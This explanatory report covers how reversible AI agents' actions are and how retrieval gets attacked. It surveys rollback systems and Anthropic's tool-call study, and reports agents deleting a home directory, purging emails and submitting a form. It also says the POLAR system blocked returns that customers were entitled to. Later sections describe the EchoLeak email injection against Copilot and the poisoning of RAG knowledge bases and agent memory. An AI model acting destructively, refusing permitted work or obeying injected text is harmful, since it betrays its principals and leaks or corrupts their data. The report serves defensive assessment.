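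In SQLite, a small database program, an agent can undo creating a table by dropping it. If a colleague has since added a row, dropping the table destroys that row and leaves the database looking exactly as it did before the agent acted. Changes to existing rows need a different method, because SQLite has already made the change permanent by the time the agent gets a response, so the database's own rollback command can't reverse it. One method that worked was to save the old value beforehand and restore it only if the row still contained what the agent wrote. This left later changes to other rows alone and did nothing if someone had changed the same row.

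These cases were chosen to test particular claims, and each was run on two or four small variants, which gave consistent results. The experiments show that such failures happen, but not how often. The writers also took turns, so the experiments don't show what happens when a colleague saves during a rollback. The careful procedures were part of the test program and don't come with the classification software, so an organisation that installs it has to build its own.

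The three conditions for restoration don't cover this problem, because a colleague is not an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi separately require that later work survive, so a recovery test has to check that the mistake is gone and that all later work is still there. PocketOS presumably had this problem on the Sunday, when rental firms that had been working in an old copy since Saturday got Friday's data back. Even if the original mistake is harmless, a delay in undoing it does damage, because it gives people time to build on the mistaken state.

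Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on the setting as on the tool, so a single reversibility label for "close tab" cannot be right in every case. In a further experiment, the authors typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor (one with formatting buttons). All three recovered the draft when the page itself saved every keystroke.

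### What the agent believes and what it has changed

Rollback can apply to an agent's epistemic state (its context and beliefs) or to the world state (what its actions have changed outside it). *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the two. The epistemic state is text, so a program can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether the world state can be restored depends on which actions the agent took.

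Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four kinds. Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged. (The name is confusing, because in computing an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of deleting a file.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable and irreversible actions are close to R2 and R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, but the two papers classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4 if it went to an outsider. Both can be right, depending on the mistake, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked price list.

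From the four kinds Zhai and colleagues derive a reversibility ratio for a task, written ρ:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

One of their test tasks is planning an event in 15 steps. The first eight steps are searches and drafts, which are idempotent or reversible. The next five are compensable, so they can be put right with some loss or extra work if the client changes their mind: sending a proposal, booking the venue, ordering the catering, sending invitations and sending a reminder. The last two are payments, which they class as irreversible. If each step uses its own tool, ρ is 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53.

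The order of the steps also matters, but the ratio doesn't reflect it. If a client switches from an indoor dinner to a barbecue before step nine, the agent loses only time. If the agent paid the venue's deposit first and drafted the budget afterwards, ρ would still be 0.53.

The ratio is also easy to inflate. Suppose the joinery workshop's agent has five tools: it can read the mailbox, read the supplier record, change that record (with the old version kept), send email and pay. Its ρ is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Adding ten more read-only tools raises ρ to 13 ÷ 15, about 0.87, but a fraudster can still steal just as much. A list of the tools left out of the numerator (here, sending email and paying) is more useful to an assessor than the ratio.

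The theory does establish, more or less by definition, that a cleverer agent cannot escape these costs once it has acted. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the tools and the workflow, for example by adding a cancellation function or postponing irreversible steps. They also propose a rule for when instructions change: the agent should find its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, go back to just before it, compensate for what it did after that point, and carry on.

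In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this rule produced work of about the same quality as restarting from scratch (3.07 versus 3.17 on a five-point scale). It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting. The tools were simulated, so the runs did not test whether a real caterer would accept a cancellation.

The evidence that a low ratio makes adaptation harder is weaker than it first appears. Quality under the rule fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when ρ was 0.25. But quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the client's final wishes from the start. About two thirds of the decline under the rule therefore seems to come from the tasks being harder in general, and the rest from having to repair earlier actions.

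### Compensation, from databases to agents

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed pairing actions with remedies as part of a solution to long database transactions that kept shorter ones waiting. A long transaction is split into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

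Sagas are faster, but other users can see and use the result of each step before the whole saga has finished, so a compensation may run after somebody has relied on that result. This happens to the colleague who adds a row to the agent's new table.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of AI agents. Each operation T has a compensating operation C, and if one operation fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed ones in reverse order. In their example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Germany:

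1. A flight to Berlin
2. A hotel in Berlin
3. A train to Cologne
4. A hotel in Cologne
5. A flight home

If no flight home is available within the budget, SagaLLM cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. It needs the booking references and cancellation deadlines to do this, so it stores them outside the language model, which might lose track of them in a long conversation.

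Chang and Geng overstate the outcome when they call it a "coherently compensated return to the original state", since their own example cancels flights "with applicable fees". If the four cancellations cost $300 in total, the traveller is back in San Francisco with no bookings and $300 less. A compensation can also fail, for instance because the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. The paper's experiments don't show how often that happens, because they used planning puzzles, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, rather than real bookings.

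*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) aims for exact restoration instead. It is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. It scores a fault's severity by adding up weighted counts of alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. A repair agent then tries a plan of up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent uses a list of the changes to reverse them, latest first.

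In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15, a bad software update raises it to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Undoing failed attempts before retrying made a large difference on a set of 13 repair problems. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of them with undo and retry, three when it could retry but not undo the last attempt's changes, and two with a single attempt.

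The proof that severity never rises above its starting point depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, which rules out the later-writer problem. The lock that enforces this applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an undo could presumably still overwrite changes made by a human engineer working on the same service. The proof also assumes that every undo is exact. It counts severity only between attempts, so it leaves out the worse service that customers got while severity was at 30, which the undo did not reverse.

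Any organisation can copy one idea from STRATUS, which is to block actions that can't be undone or replace them with ones that can. If an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a volume works on the same principle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach stops working when an action reaches external systems.

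### Looking for the way back first

Before an agent makes a call that would change something, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. The search uses the current state of the database and a handwritten catalogue of how each tool affects the data.

The catalogue sorts relations between tools into five tiers. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under certain conditions, or a compensation that leaves some loss. These three tiers score between 0 and 1. The other two, for tools that use something up and tools with effects outside the system, score zero. A compensation's score is the catalogue author's confidence multiplied by the share that is not lost, so 95% confidence and a 10% loss give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring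 step, so one step with an outside effect reduces a plan's score to zero, even if the other steps are perfectly reversible. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. At airline bookings, four of the six models improved, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that scored highest without POLAR got worse. In retail, five of the six did worse. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these have effects outside the system, even though customers are entitled to them.

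A further test raises doubts about what produced the airline gains. The researchers switched off every tier except exact inverses. The airline catalogue contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes, yet the tested model still improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue. The gains may therefore come from making fewer changes, which would help an agent that often makes wrong ones. The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody judged whether the blocked calls would have done harm.

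POLAR never carries out the recovery sequence it finds, so the sequence is untested. It is still useful because a bank or an airline can check the written steps before an accident. But the retail results suggest that reversibility shouldn't be the only test for whether an agent may act. Many tasks people give agents, such as paying a bill or answering a customer, are hard to undo even when they are exactly what the principal wanted.

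### Rewinding the agent

A last group of systems saves checkpoints that the agent can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) records one each time the model makes a decision, saving both the agent's context and the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong, and continue from there.

In one test task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files without altering them. Six of the files were deliberately damaged. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without a rewind, the agent made new damaged files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals, so the agent failed the task. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before the mistake, recovered the original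 files and kept the repairs it had already made.

On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, an agent that could only continue from its current state succeeded 62.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for an agent with AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. When they rewound the agent's context but not its files, the success rate was 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all. Apart from its note, the agent then had no record of changes that were still in its files, so it worked from incorrect information about its workspace.

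AgentRewind itself leaves an agent in that position whenever the agent's actions reach beyond the workspace, because it restores files but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the joinery workshop's agent pays a $6,200 timber invoice and then rewinds to a checkpoint before the payment, its context shows the invoice as unpaid. Unless the note mentions the payment, the agent may well pay again, bringing the total paid to $12,400.

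*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), by Yu, Yao and colleagues, is about what an agent should remember after a rewind. Their system keeps lessons about how the environment behaves and a history of earlier attempts, but drops claims about the current state. For example, an agent that picked up a key before the rewind must not still believe that it holds the key. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

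Dropping such claims is right only for things the rewind restored, which include the key but not the $6,200. An agent that can both rewind and make payments therefore needs a record of its outside actions that no rewind can erase, and it has to check that record before acting again. The bank's list of payments would work, provided the agent reads a fresh copy.

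## How often agents act irreversibly: a study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents act irreversibly, which an assessor can't tell just from knowing which tools have irreversible effects. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

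For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the calls, so Claude classified them. Claude was given the developer's instructions and the conversation up to each call, and it scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. The researchers set no strict criteria for each level, so the scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little on their own.

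Claude also checked the calls for signs of oversight. Of the calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

In this sample, the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000, and the 27% with no visible human amount to about 270,000. The overlap between these groups matters most to an assessor, but it can't be calculated from the percentages alone. If humans were visibly involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about 2,200 irreversible calls had no visible human. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000.

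### The riskiest groups

The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with high average risk or high average autonomy:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
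| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The list also leaves out kinds of action that only a few customers' agents perform, so it would miss an unusual and dangerous deployment.

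Risk differs from irreversibility. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing in the database, yet it scored twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, presumably because the record might reach the wrong person. The trading score looks low for agents that spend money on their own judgement. Perhaps the sums were small, or Claude judged many of the trades to be simulations. An average can also hide a few very risky trades. If 99 trades score 2 and one scores 10, the average is 2.08.

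### Fewer people on harder tasks

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who delegate more. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

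Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring is sensible for software, since a developer can usually test a change and revert it. It is much less useful against an irreversible call. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds, and interrupting the agent after that would not have brought it back.

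Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, and its *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. A less burdensome rule would require approval only for irreversible calls. At the 0.8% rate, a person would see about eight requests per thousand calls, but it is hard to identify those calls before they run.

The 73% is probably too high as a measure of oversight. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though the true figures could be higher because a customer's staff may review an agent's work outside the API, where Anthropic can't see them. Human involvement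 also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In the randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

### What is invisible from the API

Whether a call is irreversible often depends on facts that Claude could not see. For example, the API request to delete a volume stayed the same when Railway introduced its 48-hour delay. Anyone judging from the request alone would have to classify deletions before and after the change the same way, and would be wrong about one group.

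Tests also distort the count, because an email to an invented customer can look the same as an email to a real one. Some of the 8,000 irreversible calls may therefore have affected nobody. But tests are not always harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, although the company says the cases it found had minimal impact.

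Anthropic could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so the study covers single calls rather than whole jobs. This matters because a sequence of individually permitted calls can have an impermissible result, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. The fraud against the joinery workshop took two permitted calls, a change to a supplier's record and a payment within the limit, neither of which looks alarming by itself.

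Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and code changes are easier to undo than most actions. If none of those calls were irreversible, the rate for all other work would be about 1.6%. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 495 edits, while an invoice agent looks up four records and makes one payment. If only the payment is irreversible, the overall rate is 0.2%, but the invoice agent's rate is 20%.

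The sample also comes from one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents built on other companies' models may do different work under different controls.

### From one call to a hundred

The more calls a task takes, the likelier it is to include an irreversible one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a 100-call task would be

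1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. For a ten-call task it would be about 8%.

Real calls aren't independent, so the 55% is only an illustration. An agent that answers customers may send emails all day, while one that summarises documents may never send any. If the sample were 10,000 tasks of 100 calls each, the share of tasks containing an irreversible call could range from 0.8%, if the 8,000 irreversible calls filled 80 tasks completely, to 80%, if each belonged to a different task. A company can get a much better estimate from its own agent's logs.

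It isn't an accident rate either, since many irreversible calls do just what the principal wanted.

### Eight payments or eight thank-you notes

An agent that rarely acts irreversibly can still cause a large loss. Suppose the workshop's agent makes 1,000 calls in a month, 992 to read emails and records and eight to pay invoices. If payments count as irreversible, its rate of irreversible actions is 0.8%. At up to $10,000 each, those eight payments could cost the workshop $80,000. An agent that made the same 992 reads and sent eight thank-you notes to suppliers would have the same rate, but the worst likely outcome would be embarrassment.

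Averaging over a million calls hides differences in how much harm irreversible actions do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported incidents, including one in which a subagent (an agent doing part of a job for another agent) running GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong and ran a delete command on the user's home directory. In a count of irreversible calls, that command would count the same as sending a thank-you note. In another incident, the agent OpenClaw purged emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. The director thought the agent had lost an instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

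To judge severity, an assessor needs to identify the most harmful action the agent's authority allows, which can't be determined from the rate of irreversible actions. The rate is more useful for planning, such as estimating how many approvals a reviewer would have to handle in a day.

### Tools available and tools used

In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21.5% of tools were irreversible, about 27 times Anthropic's 0.8%. The first figure is a share of tools and the second a share of calls, so they don't conflict. If an agent has four tools for reading and one for emailing customers, 20% of its tools are irreversible, but only 1% of its calls are if it reads 99 records for every email it sends. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect, whereas Claude judged each call in context.

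Weighting tools by downloads can also raise the share that change something. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers for *How are AI agents used?* and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something. Action tools made up 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

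An action tool may do no more than edit a file, so the rate of irreversible calls could still be very low. Stein did not measure reversibility. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and the figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The calculation also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once.

Stein also counted servers with payment tools and found that they rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold growth was roughly in line with that of public tools of all kinds, which grew about 36-fold over the same period. The absolute number still matters to an assessor because many more developers can now give an agent the ability to pay without writing the connection themselves.

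### Permission by default

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether anyone has to approve a destructive tool call before it runs. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Either the server that provides the tool or the application that runs the agent can ask the user to confirm, and the researchers read the source code of both.

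The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Of 25 popular open-source applications, 16 have no approval step by default. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with each application, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, which asks for approval by default.

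Sometimes the server and the application each rely on the other to handle confirmation. One database server requests confirmation before deleting a database, but relies on the application to pass the request to the user. If the application doesn't support such requests, the server deletes the database without confirmation.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that 73% of calls had a human in the loop. Yao and colleagues gave every application equal weight, however many people use it, and tested default settings, which users can change. Anthropic's human-in-the-loop category also covers much more than approval of a particular call. Its API customers build their own agents, often with ready-made toolkits, and all 16 toolkits that Yao and colleagues examined leave approval off unless the developer adds it.

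Changing the applications' defaults would close most of the gap. If the applications asked the user before using any tool that its developer had not marked as read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4% of the pairs would run without approval. Users would also get many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

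Later figures from Anthropic suggest that even willing reviewers will struggle to keep up. By August 2026, agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Few companies use agents this heavily, but those that do can't expect a person to check every call. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's own systems.

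## Untrusted documents in retrieval: EchoLeak and poisoned knowledge bases

An agent's read-only calls can cause harm even though they change nothing themselves, because the agent answers and acts on what it reads. Retrieval means fetching documents, emails or records and placing them in the model's input, and much of that material comes from people the principal doesn't control. An outsider's email can lead an assistant to disclose other things it has read, and a false entry in a reference store can corrupt every answer that depends on it.

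### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it something, it can search the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

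The email contained an indirect prompt injection worded like ordinary business correspondence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically, which delivered the details to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had no reason to suspect it.

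Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, though, and the attacker couldn't choose when they used it or what they asked.

Copilot's access controls worked throughout, since it read only what the employee was entitled to read. The failure was in separating an outsider's text from the company's own inside the model's input. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw" in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim's researchers got past all three of Microsoft's defences: a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of the sites that the display program could contact.

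The data an attacker could reach depended on the employee's permissions, so the same flaw was much more dangerous in a finance director's Copilot than in a new trainee's. SC Media lists Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats among the material at risk. A single leak could include only what was in the model's input at the time, which covered the chat history and anything Copilot had fetched, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page.

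### How a read-only assistant leaks

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send an email on its own. An assessor who checked its tools for irreversible actions might have found none and rated it harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, which treats web visits as possible leaks once an agent has read data, might not have helped either, because it checks the agent's tool calls and the request in EchoLeak came from the program that displayed the answer. An assessment has to cover both what an agent can do and what the surrounding software does with its output.

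The developer Willison (2025) gives a more general test in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. A system is exposed if it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one blocks the attack but makes the assistant less useful. For example, Aim says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, but an assistant set up that way can't help with a customer's emailed complaint.

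Stolen data may also leave by a route the victim can't see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the request that leaked the data came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers could have missed it.

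### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, and Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Customers couldn't have repaired it themselves, and most presumably didn't know about it until June. Aim thinks most organisations using Copilot had probably been at risk, because Copilot's default settings left them exposed.

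Microsoft says no customer was affected, and Aim repeats this, citing Microsoft. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it did so on 14 June, only three days after the disclosure. The evidence is therefore mainly Microsoft's own statement. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since the attack used one of its own services to pass the data on, but its statement to Goldman doesn't explain how it checked. EchoLeak is best treated as a demonstrated way to cause serious harm, with no known victims.

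If someone had exploited EchoLeak, the fix would have protected only data that hadn't yet leaked. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, an assistant with only R0 tools could cause an R4 harm.

### Why the scores differ

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists how each scored every CVSS metric. They agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the user. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality would be high and that the service would stay available.

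Microsoft and NVD disagreed on two points. "Scope" is whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component to something under a different security authority. Microsoft said it did, and NVD said it didn't. "Integrity" is how much an attacker can alter data, which Microsoft rated low and NVD rated none.

The formula adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for its impact, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes. For NVD that gives 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. For Microsoft it gives (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3. Changing one answer at a time shows how much each disagreement matters:

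| Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (NVD) | None (NVD) | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed (Microsoft) | Low (Microsoft) | 9.3 |

The record doesn't include either side's reasons. Microsoft's answer on scope makes sense if Copilot is the flawed component and the mailboxes and files it exposed are separate systems, while NVD's makes sense if Microsoft 365 is a single system. Microsoft's view is probably more useful for assessing downstream effects, because the harm was to data outside Copilot.

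Neither score reflects whether the victim could recover. A flaw that only let the same attacker shut down the service would also have scored 7.5 with the scope unchanged, even though a service can be restored after a shutdown and a leaked document can't be made secret again.

### Planting a false answer

EchoLeak depended on instructions hidden in an email. An attacker can also harm a system that relies on retrieval by supplying false information that contains no instructions.

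Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever searches a knowledge base for passages relevant to a question, and the model bases its answer on them. The retriever converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an outsider could control a model's answer. The attacker chose a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker could add a few passages to the knowledge base but couldn't read the rest of it or use the model. For a planted passage to work, the retriever had to select it for that question, and the model had to give the false answer after reading it.

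The attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, when the attacker planted five passages per question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine ones. Its size gave little protection because nearly all the genuine passages were about something else, so they didn't displace the planted ones from the retriever's results. Zou and colleagues mention several ways to plant such passages, including editing Wikipedia, publishing a website that the knowledge base draws on, and adding them to a company's private documents as an insider.

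The experiment used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and its set-up favoured the attacker. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that when an attacker plants five passages and the retriever passes on only five, the model may receive no genuine text that conflicts with the planted passages. *Confundo* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for ignoring how real systems split documents into chunks before storing them, which means a planted text may not reach the model whole.

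A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), removed some of the attacker's advantages by allowing only one passage per question. According to Korn, its two attacks still succeeded on 95% and 97% of Natural Questions items.

### One false passage, four designs

Korn then tested one false passage against four ways of building a RAG system, all using GPT-5-mini. For each of 921 questions, the retriever's top ten results from the untampered knowledge base included a correct passage. The false passage was either a plain wrong statement or a crafted text that presented the accurate sources as outdated.

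| Design | How it uses documents | Fooled by crafted passage | Fooled by plain passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model reads ten passages and answers | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then argue | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Agent | The model decides what to search for and when to stop | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Recursive | The model writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

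The percentages cover only questions that each design answered correctly before the attack. This restriction matters most for the debate design, which gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. The recursive design's low figure may come from better reasoning or from the false passage being outnumbered 2,600 to one, and Korn can't separate the two explanations.

The plain passages are more relevant to most businesses because they resemble an outdated price list or a typing error. They produced false answers less often than the crafted passages, partly because the retriever often missed them. For three of the designs, it found the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions but nearly always found the crafted one. When the standard design retrieved a plain false passage, it gave the false answer 49.3% of the time.

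These results may understate the danger for an agent that works from business records. Every question in Korn's test had a correct passage to contradict the false one, but the joinery workshop's agent has only one record of its timber supplier's bank details. If that record is wrong, a stronger model would pay the same wrong account unless it had something to compare the record with, such as last year's invoices, or a rule that it must ring the supplier.

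### Defences that add mistakes

Researchers usually judge a defence by how many attacks it stops. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also counted the false answers that a defence introduces. They ran each question with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence.

On 100 questions from the test set HotpotQA, with one planted passage each, 60 responses mentioned the attacker's false answer both with and without a defence called TrustRAG. The defence removed the false answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read these 40 responses and found that 16 of the 20 removals were real, while only six of the 20 additions endorsed the false answer. The other 14 questioned or rejected it. A language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it.

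A simpler defence, an added instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the number of falsehoods the model endorsed from 35 to 61. The answering model was Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably handle the warning better. Still, an organisation that adds such a warning to its agent's instructions should test whether it helps.

Another defence looked for unusual patterns in the retriever's scores. With one planted passage, it caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, it caught none, presumably because the planted passages no longer stood out when they made up most of what the model read. An assessor should ask how many false entries a defence was tested against, and whether a real attacker could add more. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that detection also depends on the subject matter of the documents,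 so a success rate measured on Wikipedia may not apply to a firm's technical manuals.

### Harm that grows with use

A disclosure causes harm when the data leaves, and the owner can at least try to list what the attacker received. The harm from a false record starts later, when somebody relies on it, and grows with every use until someone notices.

Suppose the joinery workshop's agent writes quotes from a folder of product sheets, and someone changes one sheet to describe an indoor glue as weatherproof. Over the summer, the agent specifies the glue for nine garden gates. The quotes look normal, and the customers are pleased until the first gate comes apart in November. Correcting the sheet takes a minute, but the workshop has to find the other eight gates and rebuild them. There was no break-in to trigger an alarm, and a typing error would have had the same result.

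An agent with long-term memory can also carry a falsehood from one task to the next. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the workshop's problems. A supplier's document contains a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an account no longer in use.

They ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. On average, the planted content was still in memory after the first task in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it went on to cause the harmful result in a later task. The biggest drop came when the agent recalled the content but didn't act on it. The test assumed the attacker's text had already reached the agent, so the figures don't show how often that would happen in practice.

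The researchers also asked each agent to clean up its memory, without telling it what was wrong. Agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they often deleted good memories too. Only 56.1% of the clean-ups removed the bad content and kept everything they should have. With the same memory system, A-MEM, GPT-5.5 did both in 93.3% of cases in one agent program, OpenClaw, but in only 24.0% in another, Hermes. An organisation therefore can't infer from a model's reputation how well its own agent will recover.

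### Finding the bad entries

Recovering from a false record requires finding the bad entries, working out which past answers and actions relied on them, and redoing those.

One way to find poisoned entries is to work backwards from a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a program that retrieves the passages for the affected question, identifies the ones responsible, and repeats the search until no bad passages remain among the top results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system, RAGOrigin, which sorts the knowledge base by similarity to the question, gives the model one batch of passages at a time, and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. Once enough batches produce a different answer, it stops and scores each passage it has covered by how close its embedding is to the question's,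 how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It then uses clustering to separate the suspicious passages from the rest.

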